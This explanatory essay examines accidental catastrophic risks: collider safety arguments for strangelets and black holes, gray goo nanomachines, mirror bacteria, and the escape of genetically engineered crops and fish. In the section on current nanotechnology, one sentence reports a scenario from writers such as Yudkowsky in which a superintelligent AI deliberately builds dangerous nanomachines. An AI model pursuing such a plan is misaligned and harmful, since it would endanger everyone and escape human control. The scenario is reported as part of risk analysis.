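The Earth's survival is only weak evidence that RHIC could not make dangerous strangelets, because cosmic rays hit the light nuclei of the air, whereas RHIC collided gold. The Moon provides better evidence because it has no atmosphere and its soil contains iron. Jaffe and colleagues estimated that iron nuclei have struck iron there about 10^28 times in five billion years, with at least the energy of Brookhaven's older accelerator, the Alternating Gradient Synchrotron (AGS).

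When two equal beams meet head-on, a strangelet might emerge nearly at rest, but when a cosmic ray hits the Moon, the debris keeps moving in the ray's direction. Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999), in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, estimated that a strangelet moving faster than about a tenth of the speed of light would probably break up when it hit another nucleus. If strangelets form only in the slow middle of the debris, those from RHIC could survive and come to rest in the surrounding material. On the Moon, the same strangelets would be moving at more than 99.9% of the speed of light and would shatter, so the Moon's survival would not be evidence that RHIC was safe.

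Jaffe and colleagues considered this assumption bizarre. Collisions normally produce particles over a range of speeds, so a few lunar strangelets should be slow enough to survive. To allow for break-up, they counted each lunar collision as a millionth of a RHIC collision. They then calculated bounds for RHIC's planned ten years, varying which natural collisions they treated as similar enough to count. "Gold" here includes other nuclei of about the same weight or heavier.

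| Lunar collisions that count | Number in 5 billion years | Number after allowing for break-up | Upper bound for ten years of RHIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iron on iron, AGS energy | 10^28 | 10^22 | 2 × 10^−11 |
| Gold on iron, AGS energy | 10^23 | 10^17 | 2 × 10^−6 |
| Iron on iron, RHIC energy | 2 × 10^22 | 2 × 10^16 | 10^−5 |
| Gold on iron, RHIC energy | 2 × 10^17 | 2 × 10^11 | None |

The bound weakens as the comparison becomes stricter, and the closest match gives no bound at all. Jaffe and colleagues preferred the top row because they expected strangelets to form more readily at lower energies and regarded iron as heavy enough. Both reasons come from theory, so the strongest lunar bound depends on some of the same physics that the cosmic-ray argument was meant to avoid.

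### Supernovae and the published figures

Dar and colleagues looked for a closer natural match to a collider and found it in space, where two cosmic rays occasionally meet head-on with nearly equal energies. Strangelets from such a collision would be slow. They would drift in the gas between the stars until the gas collapsed into a new star, which they would then destroy. The calculation runs as follows, where p is the chance that one RHIC collision makes a slow, dangerous strangelet:

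1. Over ten billion years, head-on collisions between heavy nuclei leave about 10^−41 × p strangelets in each cubic centimetre of the galaxy.
2. The gas that forms a star like the Sun comes from about 10^57 cubic centimetres, so the average star contains 10^16 × p strangelets.
3. A strangelet that converted a star would release about a hundred times the energy of a supernova, and astronomers would see the explosion.
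4. A typical galaxy has fewer than five supernovae per thousand years. A new kind even half as common would have upset astronomers' understanding of them, so p must be below 10^−19.

At RHIC's planned 2 × 10^10 collisions a year, the annual risk is then below 2 × 10^−9, or 1 in 500 million. Dar and colleagues also considered the possibility that a star would convert too slowly to explode visibly. Their most pessimistic assumptions raised the bound a hundredfold, to 1 in 5 million a year.

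Later accounts quote these figures in different forms. The 1 in 5 million a year that Posner cites, according to Kapusta, is the bound for slow conversion. Kent gives both bounds for ten years of running, as 1 in 50 million and 1 in 500,000, so quoting 1 in 500,000 as an annual risk is a mistake. Posner's cost-benefit calculation uses 1 in 10 million a year, but Stone reports that Posner assumed this figure for the sake of argument.

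The supernova argument also has a gap. A strangelet has to last only a ten-millionth of a second to come to rest near a collider, but for the argument to work, one made in space would have to survive the millions of years that stars take to form. If strangelets lived for, say, one second, those in space would decay harmlessly, while those at RHIC could still start to grow. The lunar argument does not have this problem, because a strangelet on the Moon needs to last no longer than one at RHIC. A dangerous strangelet would therefore have to be short-lived and produced only at low speed to escape both arguments. Jaffe and colleagues thought this combination highly contrived, but conceded that no purely empirical limit was totally satisfactory.

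The bound is much weaker for lead collisions at the LHC. Their energy is about 30 times that of RHIC's collisions, and natural collisions at that energy are rarer. Dar and colleagues calculated that the safety margin shrinks by a factor of about 53,000, which raises the upper limit on the risk from 1 in 500 million a year to roughly 1 in 10,000 a year. They recommended either better astronomical limits or more reliance on the theory of heavy-ion collisions. The bound depends heavily on the choice of comparison, since counting iron as equivalent to lead would strengthen it by a factor of about 10^11.

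### Black holes and dense stars

If the LHC produced black holes, a few might be slow enough for the Earth's gravity to hold them, whereas one produced by a cosmic ray would start out at nearly the speed of light. Giddings and Mangano (2008), in *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*, examined whether this difference could make the LHC dangerous, assuming that black holes never evaporate.

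An electrically charged black hole would lose energy to the atoms it passed. The Earth would stop one with a mass of up to about 7 TeV, and the Sun would stop much heavier ones. Cosmic rays would have left many such black holes inside both, so the survival of the Earth and Sun rules out a danger from charged ones. A neutral black hole would interact only through gravity and would probably fly straight through either body. Physicists know of no consistent theory in which a black hole can shed its charge but cannot evaporate. Giddings and Mangano still considered neutral black holes that cannot evaporate, because the survival of the Earth and Sun does not rule out a danger from them.

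How fast a neutral black hole would grow depends on the distance below which extra dimensions make gravity unusually strong. If this distance is less than about 200 ångströms (an ångström is roughly the radius of an atom), a black hole inside the Earth would not grow significantly before the Sun died. If it is larger, the Earth might be in danger sooner. But cosmic rays would then also have made black holes in white dwarfs and neutron stars, collapsed stars dense enough to stop even neutral black holes. Those black holes would have consumed their stars in less time than the stars are known to have existed, which rules out any distance above about 15 ångströms.

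The two ranges overlap, so together they cover every case. Giddings and Mangano also made pessimistic assumptions, using the fastest possible growth in the Earth and the slowest possible growth in the stars. They concluded there was no significant risk, but did not calculate a probability of disaster. The argument still requires cosmic rays to reach the surfaces of these stars through strong magnetic fields, which they had to model.

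*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) describes how the case against dangerous black holes changed. The risk was dismissed in 1999, CERN's 2003 report relied on evaporation, and the 2008 argument added evidence from dense stars. The 2008 version is better because it still holds if one part fails, but it does not automatically cover more powerful machines. Sokolov and Pshirkov (2016), in *Possibility of hypothetical stable micro black hole production*, repeated the analysis for a proposed 100 TeV collider and excluded the production of charged stable black holes.

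### A bound is not an estimate

A weak upper bound on risk may only mean that there is little relevant evidence. The lunar bounds for RHIC alone range from 2 × 10^−11 to no limit at all. As Kent emphasises, all of them are consistent with a true risk of zero, which is what current theory implies. It would therefore be wrong to say that RHIC had a 1 in 5 million chance per year of destroying the Earth.

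It is also wrong to treat a bound as proof of safety. Dar and colleagues wrote that RHIC could safely run for 500 million years, but Kent points out that their figures do not support this. If the risk equalled the bound of 1 in 500 million a year, the chance of disaster over that period would be about 63%. Kent's own standard for an acceptable risk is far stricter than either of their bounds.

Kent also suggests how the RHIC physicists may have come to overrate the Moon's survival as evidence of safety. The lunar bound of 10^−5 implies that if RHIC were almost certain to make a dangerous strangelet, cosmic rays should have made about 100,000 of them on the Moon, and its chance of surviving would be e^(−100,000). The Moon's survival therefore rules out near-certain disaster. But if the risk at RHIC were 1 in 100,000, the Moon would have received only one such strangelet on average and would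 have had a 37% chance of surviving. Its survival is almost no evidence against a risk of that size, which most people would still find alarming.

### The observer selection effect

The bounds above don't account for a flaw in the third premise. Like Posner's argument about older civilizations, it uses our survival as evidence, but only survivors can observe anything, a problem called an observer selection effect. In an example from Tegmark and Bostrom, vacuum decay typically sterilises each neighbourhood every 10,000 years, and we have been lucky. In *Probing the Improbable*, Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) note that RHIC had run for five years before Tegmark and Bostrom pointed out this gap. They argue that the chance of a flaw in a safety argument can exceed the risk it calculates.

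For strangelets and black holes, we can close the gap fairly easily by looking at objects whose destruction we would have survived. All the planets from Mercury to Neptune are intact, and so are many stars more than ten billion years old. This argument fails only if their destruction would also have destroyed us, for example by sending strangelets our way. The gap is harder to close for vacuum decay, because we could never see a region that a bubble had destroyed, and this undermines the bound of 2 × 10^−36.

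Tegmark and Bostrom's solution uses the date of the Earth's formation. Suppose that disasters strike at random, with an average interval of τ. The chance that a region escapes for a time t is then e^(−t/τ). If τ is short, hardly any late-forming planets survive long enough to have observers, so most observers should live on planets that formed early. The number of observers on planets that formed at time t is therefore proportional to

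f(t) × e^(−t/τ)

where f(t) is the rate at which habitable planets form. The time that intelligent life takes to evolve drops out of the comparison, as long as it does not depend on when the planet formed.

If τ were one billion years, a planet that formed four billion years before the Earth would be e^4, or about 55, times as likely to last long enough to have observers. If τ were 10,000 years, the factor would be e^400,000, and we would almost certainly find ourselves on an older planet. But the Earth formed fairly late, 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. Using a model of planet formation, Tegmark and Bostrom concluded that τ exceeds 2.5 billion years with 95% confidence and 1.1 billion years with 99.9% confidence. Such disasters therefore happen at most about once per billion years.

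To apply this to accelerators, they used the Brookhaven report's estimate that nature would trigger a disaster at least 1,000 times as often as an accelerator would. Dividing the limit of one natural disaster per billion years by 1,000 gives an accelerator risk of at most 10^−12 a year.

This answers the problem of selection, but the factor of 1,000 assumes that natural collisions are equivalent to artificial ones. If strangelets are dangerous only when they form at rest, for example, the date of the Earth's formation is not evidence that accelerators are safe. The result also relies on a single planet and on a model of when others formed. The argument is a good reply for vacuum decay, where the speed of the debris hardly matters. Its bound is far weaker than 2 × 10^−36, but it does not rely on our survival as evidence.

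### What years of safe running add

By 2004 RHIC had operated for four years without disaster, but Posner argued that this should not change estimates of the risk. According to Stone, Posner contrasted RHIC with an object that has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being a live land mine. If someone steps on the object and it doesn't explode, they should lower that estimate, perhaps radically. But Posner thought a few safe years at RHIC could not falsify a very low probability of disaster. Stone replied that, under Bayes' theorem, the safe years should lower the probability even further.

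Bayes' theorem is the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence:

P(dangerous, given safe years) = P(dangerous) × P(safe years, if dangerous) ÷ P(safe years)

Suppose there was a one-in-a-million chance that RHIC was dangerous, and that a dangerous machine would have a 10% chance of destroying the Earth each year. Such a machine would have a 66% chance (0.9^4) of running for four years without disaster. After four safe years, the chance that RHIC was dangerous would fall to about 1 in 1.5 million, and after 25 years to about 1 in 14 million. But if a dangerous machine had only a 1 in 5 million chance of disaster each year, it would have a 99.9995% chance of running for 25 years without one, so 25 safe years would barely change the chance that RHIC was dangerous.

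Stone is therefore right that the probability should fall, and if the danger is a small, steady risk, Posner is nearly right about how much. The land mine case is different because a live mine would probably explode at the first step.

The operating record is now much longer. RHIC began colliding gold nuclei in 2000 and made its last collisions in February 2026. Upgrades had raised its rate of gold collisions to more than 40 times the original design. The LHC has collided protons since 2009 and lead nuclei since 2010. Its proton collisions reached 13 TeV in 2015 and 13.6 TeV in 2022, close to the design energy. CERN scheduled a long shutdown for upgrades from mid-2026. Tens of quadrillions of proton collisions have occurred in each of the LHC's two largest detectors, without any sign of a microscopic black hole.

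Statistically, 25 safe years exclude an annual risk above about 11% with 95% confidence. This bound is far weaker than those from nature, because a machine has produced far fewer collisions than cosmic rays have. Earlier accelerators provide some further evidence about the safety of colliding heavy nuclei. Dar and colleagues estimated that one CERN experiment had already recorded as many lead collisions as RHIC would make gold collisions in a century, though at less than a tenth of the energy.

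The observer selection effect applies here too, because nobody would be alive to examine the safety record if RHIC had destroyed the Earth. The calculation with Bayes' theorem assumes that our survival is ordinary evidence. Someone who rejects that assumption could agree with Posner that RHIC's years of safe operation add no evidence that it is safe.

That objection does not apply to the detector measurements. *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* reports that the particles RHIC produced, including those with strange quarks, fit a simple model in which yields depend only on the temperature and the net density of protons and neutrons (their excess over their antiparticles). The temperature is similar at the LHC and the net density is lower, so the LHC should make strangelets less often than RHIC, if either can make them at all. This strengthens the safety case at the LHC's higher energy,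 where the supernova bound is weakest. It is also better evidence than survival alone, because the measurements could have contradicted the model without anyone being harmed.

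## Self-replicating nanomachines

The feared accident with self-replicating nanomachines, known as gray goo, is that they escape and consume all living matter. Physicists could compare particle accelerators with cosmic rays, but these machines have only a loose natural counterpart in bacteria, which feed, copy themselves and spread without help.

Most nanotechnology carries no such danger, because only self-replication could produce gray goo. The term includes materials and devices with features measured in billionths of a metre, such as sunscreen particles and parts of computer chips. According to Stone, Posner separates self-assembly, in which simple parts combine into a more complex structure, from self-replication, in which a complex system reproduces itself. Soap molecules assemble themselves into the film of a bubble, but the bubble does not make more bubbles. Posner expected nanotechnology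 to rely on self-assembly, because building such small machines one by one would cost too much.

A self-replicating machine that needs finished components may be harmless, because it stops copying itself when the supply runs out. To become gray goo, it would have to make its own components from leaves, soil and animals.

### Drexler's argument

In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the American engineer K. Eric Drexler proposed an "assembler", a machine smaller than a living cell. It would follow instructions on a molecular tape, using arms to bond molecules together in chosen positions. With materials, energy and the right tape, it could build another assembler. Drexler pointed out that artificial leaves no more efficient than the solar cells of the time could outcompete real plants. Tough artificial "bacteria" that ate almost anything might outcompete real bacteria and "reduce the biosphere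 to dust in a matter of days".

Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, reprint his estimate of the speed. Drexler put the parts of a replicator at under 150 million atoms and allowed a billion to be safe. At a million atoms a second, it would copy itself in 1,000 seconds, about as fast as a bacterium in good conditions. The total then grows as

mass after time t = starting mass × 2^(t ÷ copying time)

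One replicator weighs about 2 × 10^−17 kilograms if most of its atoms are carbon. After ten hours and 36 doublings, there would be more than 68 billion machines, weighing about a milligram in total. They would weigh a tonne after 18 hours, and after 29 hours they would contain as much carbon as all life on Earth. Nine hours later they would outweigh the planet, though in practice they would run out of material long before then. A doubling population stays inconspicuous for most of its growth because the last ten doublings, which here take less than three hours, multiply it a thousandfold.

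### What slows the doubling

In *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*, the nanotechnology researcher Robert Freitas (2000) worked out the physical limits that this calculation leaves out. He began with a faster machine than Drexler's, one that had 70 million atoms and copied itself in 100 seconds. If nothing held it back, it would convert the living world into copies of itself in about two hours.

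Self-replicating nanomachines drifting on the wind at 10 metres per second would need roughly a month to spread across the globe from one place. An attacker could cut this to 40 minutes by releasing them at a million evenly spaced sites, but an accident would normally start at a single site.

Self-replicating nanomachines also need fuel. Natural radioactivity supplies less than a millionth of a watt per cubic metre of rock, whereas nanomachine designs require at least 100,000 watts per cubic metre of machinery. Living matter is a much better source. On land it holds about ten times as much energy per square metre as sunlight delivers in a working day, and it also supplies carbon. Other elements could run short. The designs of the time needed so much sulphur that gathering it might make copying take up to 41 times as long, though a different design could use less.

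Waste heat is the most severe limit in Freitas's analysis. He assumed that building a kilogram of nanomachines would release about 100 million joules, and that life on Earth weighs about 5 × 10^15 kilograms. Converting all of it would therefore release 5 × 10^23 joules. A planet 4°C warmer radiates about 10^16 watts more into space, so

time = 5 × 10^23 joules ÷ 10^16 watts = 5 × 10^7 seconds, or about 20 months

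Machines that worked faster would heat the planet more and be easier to notice. If they let the average temperature rise to 27°C, heat would end their exponential growth when they had consumed 0.001% of living matter, and the remaining doublings would take about seven months.

Heat would slow the process but not stop it. On the same assumptions, the machines could finish in about two weeks without boiling the water in their food. Freitas's optimism depends on people using the extra time, and his abstract lists "our determination and readiness to stop them" as the most important limit. Plant regrowth would offset the losses only if the machines consumed less than a threshold somewhere between 0.4% and 10% of living matter a year.

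Freitas's "gray dust" scenario leaves little time to respond. Airborne machines would build themselves from gases in the air and run on sunlight. If they started out evenly spread, they would go from blocking 1% of sunlight to blocking nearly all of it in only three and a half hours. Freitas argued that sensitive dust monitors could raise the alarm much earlier, and that defenders could release non-replicating robots from a million sites to drag fine nets through the atmosphere. This would require defensive technology as advanced as the machines themselves, in place before the accident.

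### Could anyone build one?

The best-known critic of the assembler was Richard Smalley, a chemist who shared a Nobel Prize for discovering football-shaped molecules of carbon. In 2001 he raised two objections. An assembler would have to hold many atoms at once to control a chemical reaction, and its "fingers", themselves made of atoms, would be too fat to fit. The fingers would also be sticky, because an atom that bonded to one might not come off.

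Drexler answered in an open letter published by the Foresight Institute, which he had founded. He wrote that his assemblers neither had nor needed such fingers. They would guide whole reactive molecules into position, and enzymes and ribosomes (the structures that build proteins in cells) already do precise chemistry without fingers.

Drexler and Smalley continued the argument in *Chemical & Engineering News* in December 2003. Smalley accepted that something like an enzyme or ribosome could do precise chemistry, but enzymes work in water, and he doubted that a water-based system could make the hard materials Drexler had in mind. Drexler replied that he was proposing dry machinery, more like a factory than a cell, but neither had an experiment that could settle the matter.

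Smalley's objections weaken the case for a dry, diamond-hard replicator that can build almost anything, but they do not rule out self-replication, because bacteria copy themselves. Many participants at a 2003 Royal Society workshop thought that self-replicating "nanorobots" were probably physically impossible. That may be true, but only if they meant mechanical devices.

Freitas and Merkle report that in 2003 the US House of Representatives asked for a study of safe nanotechnology that would include self-replicating machines and their release into nature. The law that Congress finally passed required only a study of whether molecular self-assembly was feasible for manufacturing. The National Research Council carried out that study and concluded in 2006 that nobody could reliably predict the speed, error rate or efficiency such manufacturing might reach.

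### Would anyone build one that could live in the wild?

By 2004 Drexler himself thought the fear of gray goo had done harm. He and Chris Phoenix, another nanotechnology researcher, published the paper *Safe Exponential Manufacturing*. Summarising it in *You have been 'grey gooed'*, Drexler (2004) wrote that non-replicating systems offer a simpler and more efficient way to manufacture things with molecular precision. A factory could use fixed machinery to make products, including the parts of another factory, without any component being able to function outside it.

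This is a strong argument against the first premise of the accident argument. A machine that lived in the wild would have to find and digest many kinds of food, carry its own blueprint and withstand the weather. These abilities would make it worse at manufacturing, so a company would have no reason to add them, and they are too complicated to appear by mistake. Freitas had already judged such machines "highly unlikely to arise solely by accident", because building them would take a long and deliberate effort. But someone might make that effort to build a weapon, or to create artificial life for its own sake. If the machine then escaped from a laboratory, that would still be an accident.

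Nanotechnologists also proposed rules to keep replicators dependent on people. According to Stone, Posner cites guidelines that would limit nanomachines to power sources not found in nature, which excludes sunlight. Freitas and Merkle, who helped draft the Foresight Institute's guidelines, write that a machine might need an artificial fuel, an artificial "vitamin" found only in the factory, or instructions sent by broadcast. They add that its blueprint could be encrypted so that any copying error would scramble the whole design, which would keep the machines from evolving a way around the other restrictions.

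Biologists have tested the vitamin idea on living cells. In 2015 two American teams altered gut bacteria so that they depended on an artificial amino acid. When the teams withheld it, they found no survivors among hundreds of billions of cells. The safeguard can therefore work well, but only if builders adopt it. The Foresight guidelines were voluntary, and anyone who wanted a machine that could survive in the wild would ignore them.

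### Joy's case for giving up the research

In April 2000 Bill Joy, chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, argued in *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us* that safeguards would not be enough (Joy, 2000). He worried about genetic engineering and robots as well as nanotechnology, because all three could produce things that copy themselves. A bomb explodes only once, he wrote, whereas "one bot can become many". He thought gray goo could begin with a simple laboratory accident.

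Drexler had proposed defending the living world with a "shield" of nanomachines that would act as its immune system. Joy objected that nothing could prevent the shield from attacking the living world itself, as a person's immune system sometimes attacks the body. Freitas's defensive robots avoid the worst of this problem because they do not replicate, but people would still have to deploy them worldwide and rely on them to choose the right targets.

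Joy concluded that the only realistic alternative was "relinquishment", meaning giving up the most dangerous technologies and limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge. His model was the American decision to abandon biological weapons and the later treaties against biological and chemical weapons. He admitted that nanotechnology would be harder to police because companies would do most of the work, civilian and military uses would overlap, and inspections would intrude on trade secrets and privacy.

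The precedent is less encouraging than Joy suggested, because the Soviet Union secretly ran the largest biological weapons programme in history after signing the 1972 treaty. Joy also treated accidents and misuse together. A ban that careful laboratories obeyed would prevent most accidents, but an attacker could ignore it. A ban would also mean giving up the cheap solar power and new medicines that Joy himself expected from nanotechnology.

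Freitas and Merkle defended further research by pointing out that people have lived with replicators, from horses to the yeast in beer, for thousands of years and have managed the risks. But diseases, predators and competitors limit the numbers of horses and yeast, and gray goo is frightening because it might have none of these.

### Why Posner and the Royal Society set it aside

Posner was content to leave such a distant danger alone because, as Stone reports, people would have plenty of time to learn about it and could respond once they understood it. This reasoning holds only if the technology arrives gradually. Joy thought that the breakthrough to uncontrolled self-replication could come suddenly, as the cloning of a mammal had. He also thought that the advance needed for assemblers was "quite likely within the next 20 years". More than 26 years have passed without it, so Posner has been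 right about the timing so far.

The Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering reached a similar conclusion in 2004, after a year-long study for the British government. They found no evidence that anyone would develop mechanical self-replicating nanomachines in the foreseeable future, and turned to existing hazards. The Register's *Scientists call for nanotech caution* (2004) describes their concern about nanoparticles, tiny specks of material that might damage health or the environment. They wanted the law to treat nanoparticles and nanotubes as new chemicals, which would require safety tests and labels. This was a sensible priority for regulators with limited time, but the finding does not rule out self-replicating nanomachines in the more distant future.

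### What exists by 2026

Researchers have built artificial structures that copy themselves, but none that could do so outside the laboratory. In 2017 a group at New York University reported replicating tiny rafts of folded DNA. Each raft served as a template on which loose pieces lined up to form a copy. The researchers controlled the process with heating, cooling and ultraviolet light, and made more than seven million copies of a pattern in 24 cycles. In 2023 members of the group described DNA robots about 100 nanometres across that could fold and join pieces into three-dimensional copies of themselves.

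This is exponential growth, so the doubling in Drexler's sum is no longer hypothetical. But the robots copy themselves only from pieces of DNA that the researchers designed and supplied, and only under controlled conditions, neither of which they would have outside the test tube. They resemble the robot arms in an older proposal in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, which would build more arms from supplied parts, with power and control signals from outside. The book calls that arrangement "inherently safe".

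Artificial intelligence has made some of the components easier to design, and programs can now design new proteins that work when chemists make them. But a protein is far simpler than a machine that can feed itself, and there is little sign that these tools have revived the fear of accidental gray goo among chemists. Some writers on AI, such as Eliezer Yudkowsky, think a superintelligent system could develop dangerous nanomachines. In their scenario, the system would build the nanomachines on purpose, and the accident would be creating the AI.

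### Mirror bacteria

Concern about runaway replicators returned in December 2024, this time about living cells. Many molecules come in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like left and right hands. Life on Earth builds its proteins from left-handed components and its DNA from right-handed ones. A mirror bacterium, which nobody has made, would use the reverse of each. In the journal *Science*, 38 scientists, including some who had once hoped to create mirror cells, warned against making them.

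They reasoned that organisms often recognise and attack one another through molecules that fit together, as a glove fits one hand and not the other. Immune systems might fail to detect mirror bacteria or break them down. Viruses that infect ordinary bacteria could not infect mirror ones, and many microbes that eat bacteria might be unable to digest them. Mirror bacteria could then cause deadly infections in people, animals and plants, and persist in soil and water.

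Several premises of the accident argument are stronger for mirror bacteria than for gray goo. Ordinary bacteria show that cells of this general design can live and multiply in the wild, whereas no one knows whether Drexler's machines could work. The process would sustain itself because bacteria reproduce. The fourth premise is stronger too, because a population established in the soil might be impossible to recall, and people would have no chance to learn from a first mistake. It is also easier to see why someone might make such a cell, since scientists were interested in mirror life for its own sake and as a possible source of long-lasting drugs.

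The third premise is the most doubtful. Much of the food in nature has the wrong handedness for a mirror cell, so mirror bacteria might grow slowly or lose out to ordinary ones. The 38 scientists thought that mirror bacteria could find enough food without handedness, but nobody has tested this on a whole cell, and a test would require creating the bacteria they feared. The direct evidence comes from mirror proteins, which resist digestion and tend to provoke weak immune responses. Some existing antibiotics should work against mirror bacteria, and people could protect themselves in ways that wild plants and animals could not. The argument supports a fear of mass death and widespread ecological damage better than a fear of extinction.

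In 2024 the group estimated that making a mirror bacterium would take at least a decade and a large investment. It recommended that researchers stop pursuing mirror organisms and that funders not support such work, unless compelling evidence showed that the danger was not real. It did not ask for an end to research on individual mirror molecules, which cannot reproduce and may be useful as medicines. This is a much narrower form of what Joy called relinquishment, because it gives up only one kind of organism.

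Scientists discussed the proposal in Paris and Manchester in 2025. Most accepted that nobody should make a mirror cell, but they disagreed about how far research could safely go towards one. A strict limit might block useful chemistry, while a loose one could leave someone less careful only a short step from making a cell. UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary worldwide moratorium on creating mirror cells. In January 2026 the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* included mirror life among the dangers it considered in setting its Doomsday Clock, and noted that the international community still had no plan for it.

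## Engineered crops and animals

Unlike gray goo and mirror bacteria, genetically modified crops already exist. Farmers have grown them widely since 1996 and now plant them on more than 200 million hectares a year. Most carry a gene that lets the crop survive a weedkiller, a gene for a protein that poisons insects, or both. Because these crops reproduce like any other plants, they could plausibly keep spreading on their own, though it is much less clear how that would kill everyone.

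Stone reports a scenario from Posner in which gene splicing gives crops the vigour of weeds, and the genes then escape into wild plants of the same species, which become "destructively aggressive and herbicide resistant". Posner still thought the crops were worth growing. Engineered salmon might similarly escape and destroy native fish, an image Posner also used for robots and humans.

For either accident to end in human extinction, five things would have to happen:

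1. Gene flow carries the inserted gene into wild or weedy relatives, or the engineered organism itself escapes.
2. The gene helps its carriers survive or reproduce in the wild.
3. The carriers spread around the world.
4. They destroy most of the food supply.
5. People find no substitute in time.

The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, recommend a similar calculation for engineered animals. Assessors multiply the chance that the environment is exposed to the animal by the chance that exposure causes harm. The evidence for the five steps is very uneven, because the first has happened repeatedly and the last two have never come close to happening.

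### Gene flow and escapes

Creeping bentgrass is the best-documented case of an engineered plant escaping. Two American companies made this lawn grass resistant to the weedkiller glyphosate for use on golf courses, but never sold it. In 2003 it was growing in test fields in Oregon, and government scientists found that its pollen had fertilised other bentgrass up to 21 kilometres away. Wind also scattered the seed. The grass later turned up along irrigation ditches in another part of the state, where it is a nuisance because glyphosate is the usual way of clearing ditches.

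Oilseed rape routinely escapes from cultivated fields. In 2010 researchers surveyed roadsides in North Dakota and found the plant at nearly half of their stops, and at about 80% of those it carried an engineered resistance gene. Two plants each resisted two weedkillers, a combination that no company sold, so engineered varieties had evidently bred with each other. In Quebec, a glyphosate-resistance gene passed from oilseed rape into a weedy relative and persisted for at least six years in a field where nobody sprayed glyphosate, though it became much rarer.

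Engineered animals have escaped too. Mongabay's *GM fish engineered to glow in the dark are found in Brazil* (2022) describes a survey of five creeks in the Atlantic Forest, all of which contained zebrafish with added genes for fluorescence. Brazil had banned these aquarium fish in 2017, but they had apparently escaped from fish farms. They were breeding in two of the creeks, year-round in one of them. The survey's lead author, André Magalhães, feared that they would compete with native fish for food and eat some of them. William Muir, an American geneticist who had assessed the fish for US regulators, called the survey "almost a study about nothing". He said that exotic species were invading the creeks and that the added gene was not the problem. His point is fair, because ordinary zebrafish are also foreign to Brazil and eat the same things. The survey is still good evidence that a ban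 on sales does not keep a popular animal out of rivers.

### Does the gene help in the wild?

A gene that protects a plant from weedkiller does not help it where nobody sprays, and may harm it. In a British experiment that ended in 2000, researchers planted engineered and ordinary oilseed rape, maize, sugar beet and potatoes in 12 habitats and followed them for ten years. The engineered plants never persisted longer or spread further than the ordinary ones, and almost all of both kinds died out. Crops with one added gene still depend on ploughing, fertiliser and weeding.

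Wild relatives are better equipped than crops to survive outside farms, and a useful gene can help them. In a 2003 experiment, wild sunflowers with an engineered gene against caterpillars suffered less damage and, at one of two sites, produced 55% more seeds. Chinese researchers crossed weedy rice with rice engineered to make extra copies of the enzyme that the herbicide glyphosate attacks. Some of the hybrids produced more than twice as many seeds as comparable plants without the gene, even without spraying. This surprising result means regulators can't assume that a resistance gene is harmless away from farms. But more seeds don't necessarily lead to more plants, since competition, disease and grazing may keep the population from growing.

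In 2016 a committee of the National Academies reviewed two decades of experience with engineered crops. It confirmed that gene flow had occurred but found no case in which a gene from an engineered crop had harmed the environment by moving into a wild relative. It also warned that the complexity of long-term environmental changes makes it difficult to draw firm conclusions.

Later work has weakened the committee's finding slightly. In 2021 a Mexican team reported on wild cotton in Yucatán that had acquired genes from engineered cotton. Cotton plants secrete nectar that attracts ants, which defend the plants against other insects. The added genes had changed the supply of nectar and the species of ants that came. Plants with the gene for glyphosate resistance suffered more insect damage than their neighbours. This ecological effect is a worry for anyone who wants to conserve wild cotton, but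 the gene was making its carriers weaker, and Posner's scenario requires a gene that makes them stronger.

### Herbicide-resistant weeds

Weeds that resist herbicides are a serious problem for farmers, and most of this resistance arises through ordinary natural selection. When farmers spray the same chemical year after year, they kill the susceptible weeds and leave the few that happen to resist it, which then produce the next generation. People often cite resistant weeds as proof that engineered genes have escaped, but resistance can evolve without any gene from the crop. Glyphosate-resistant ryegrass appeared in Australia in 1996, before anyone there grew a glyphosate-resistant crop.

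The most damaging example is Palmer amaranth, a fast-growing pigweed whose resistance to glyphosate spread across the cotton fields of the American South from about 2005. Geneticists found that resistant plants carried up to about 160 copies of their own gene for the enzyme that glyphosate blocks, so they made more of the enzyme than the herbicide could disable. The weed did not acquire this resistance from the crop's DNA, but engineered crops contributed to the problem because they allowed farmers to spray glyphosate over growing crops and rely on it almost exclusively. About 60 weed species now have glyphosate-resistant populations.

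Gene flow does explain resistance in weedy rice. Since 2002, rice farmers in the Americas have planted varieties that tolerate another group of herbicides, and the weed has picked up the trait by crossing with the crop. But breeders produced these varieties by inducing mutations, without inserting any foreign gene. Conventional breeding can therefore cause the accident that Posner feared from genetic engineering, at least on the scale of a field.

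### From a bad weed to a world without food

A resistance gene can spread only among plants that interbreed. It might spread through the world's weedy rice, but pollen could not carry it from there into thistles or pines. Climate and soil also limit where each species can grow, and no known weed thrives in the Arctic, the Sahara and the tropics alike. Some invasive plants, such as water hyacinth, have reached every continent except Antarctica, mostly because people carried them, but even these plants cover only suitable habitats.

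The fourth step fails by a wide margin. Weed scientists have estimated that if North American farmers stopped controlling weeds, they would lose about half their maize and soybeans. Losses like that everywhere would cause the worst famine in history, but the remaining half of the harvest would still feed billions of people. Even a weed that resisted every herbicide could be controlled with hoes, ploughs and mowing.

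Disease is a more plausible cause of crop loss than weeds, especially where every field contains nearly the same plant. In 1970 about 85% of American maize shared a trait that seed companies had bred in to save labour. The trait also made the plants susceptible to a fungus, which destroyed roughly 15% of the national crop. The loss resulted from the crop's uniformity, and genetic engineering played no part in it. Companies were able to replace the susceptible seed within about two years because other varieties were available.

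Human extinction would require the loss of wheat, rice, maize, potatoes, cassava and hundreds of minor crops, and then of livestock, fish and seaweed, before anyone adapted. People could also build factories to make food from bacteria that live on natural gas or hydrogen, as several companies already do on a small scale. These factories could not replace farming in time to save most people, but they would only have to feed a few thousand to prevent extinction.

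### The Trojan gene

The second step above assumes that a gene must benefit its carriers to spread. In 1999 Muir and the biologist Richard Howard described a gene that could spread while harming the population. Purdue News' *Transgenic fish could threaten wild populations* (2000) explains their reasoning. They added a growth hormone gene to medaka, a small Japanese fish. Large males attract more females, so the gene would spread through mating. But fewer of the engineered young survived, so the population would shrink as the gene became common. They called this the "Trojan gene hypothesis".

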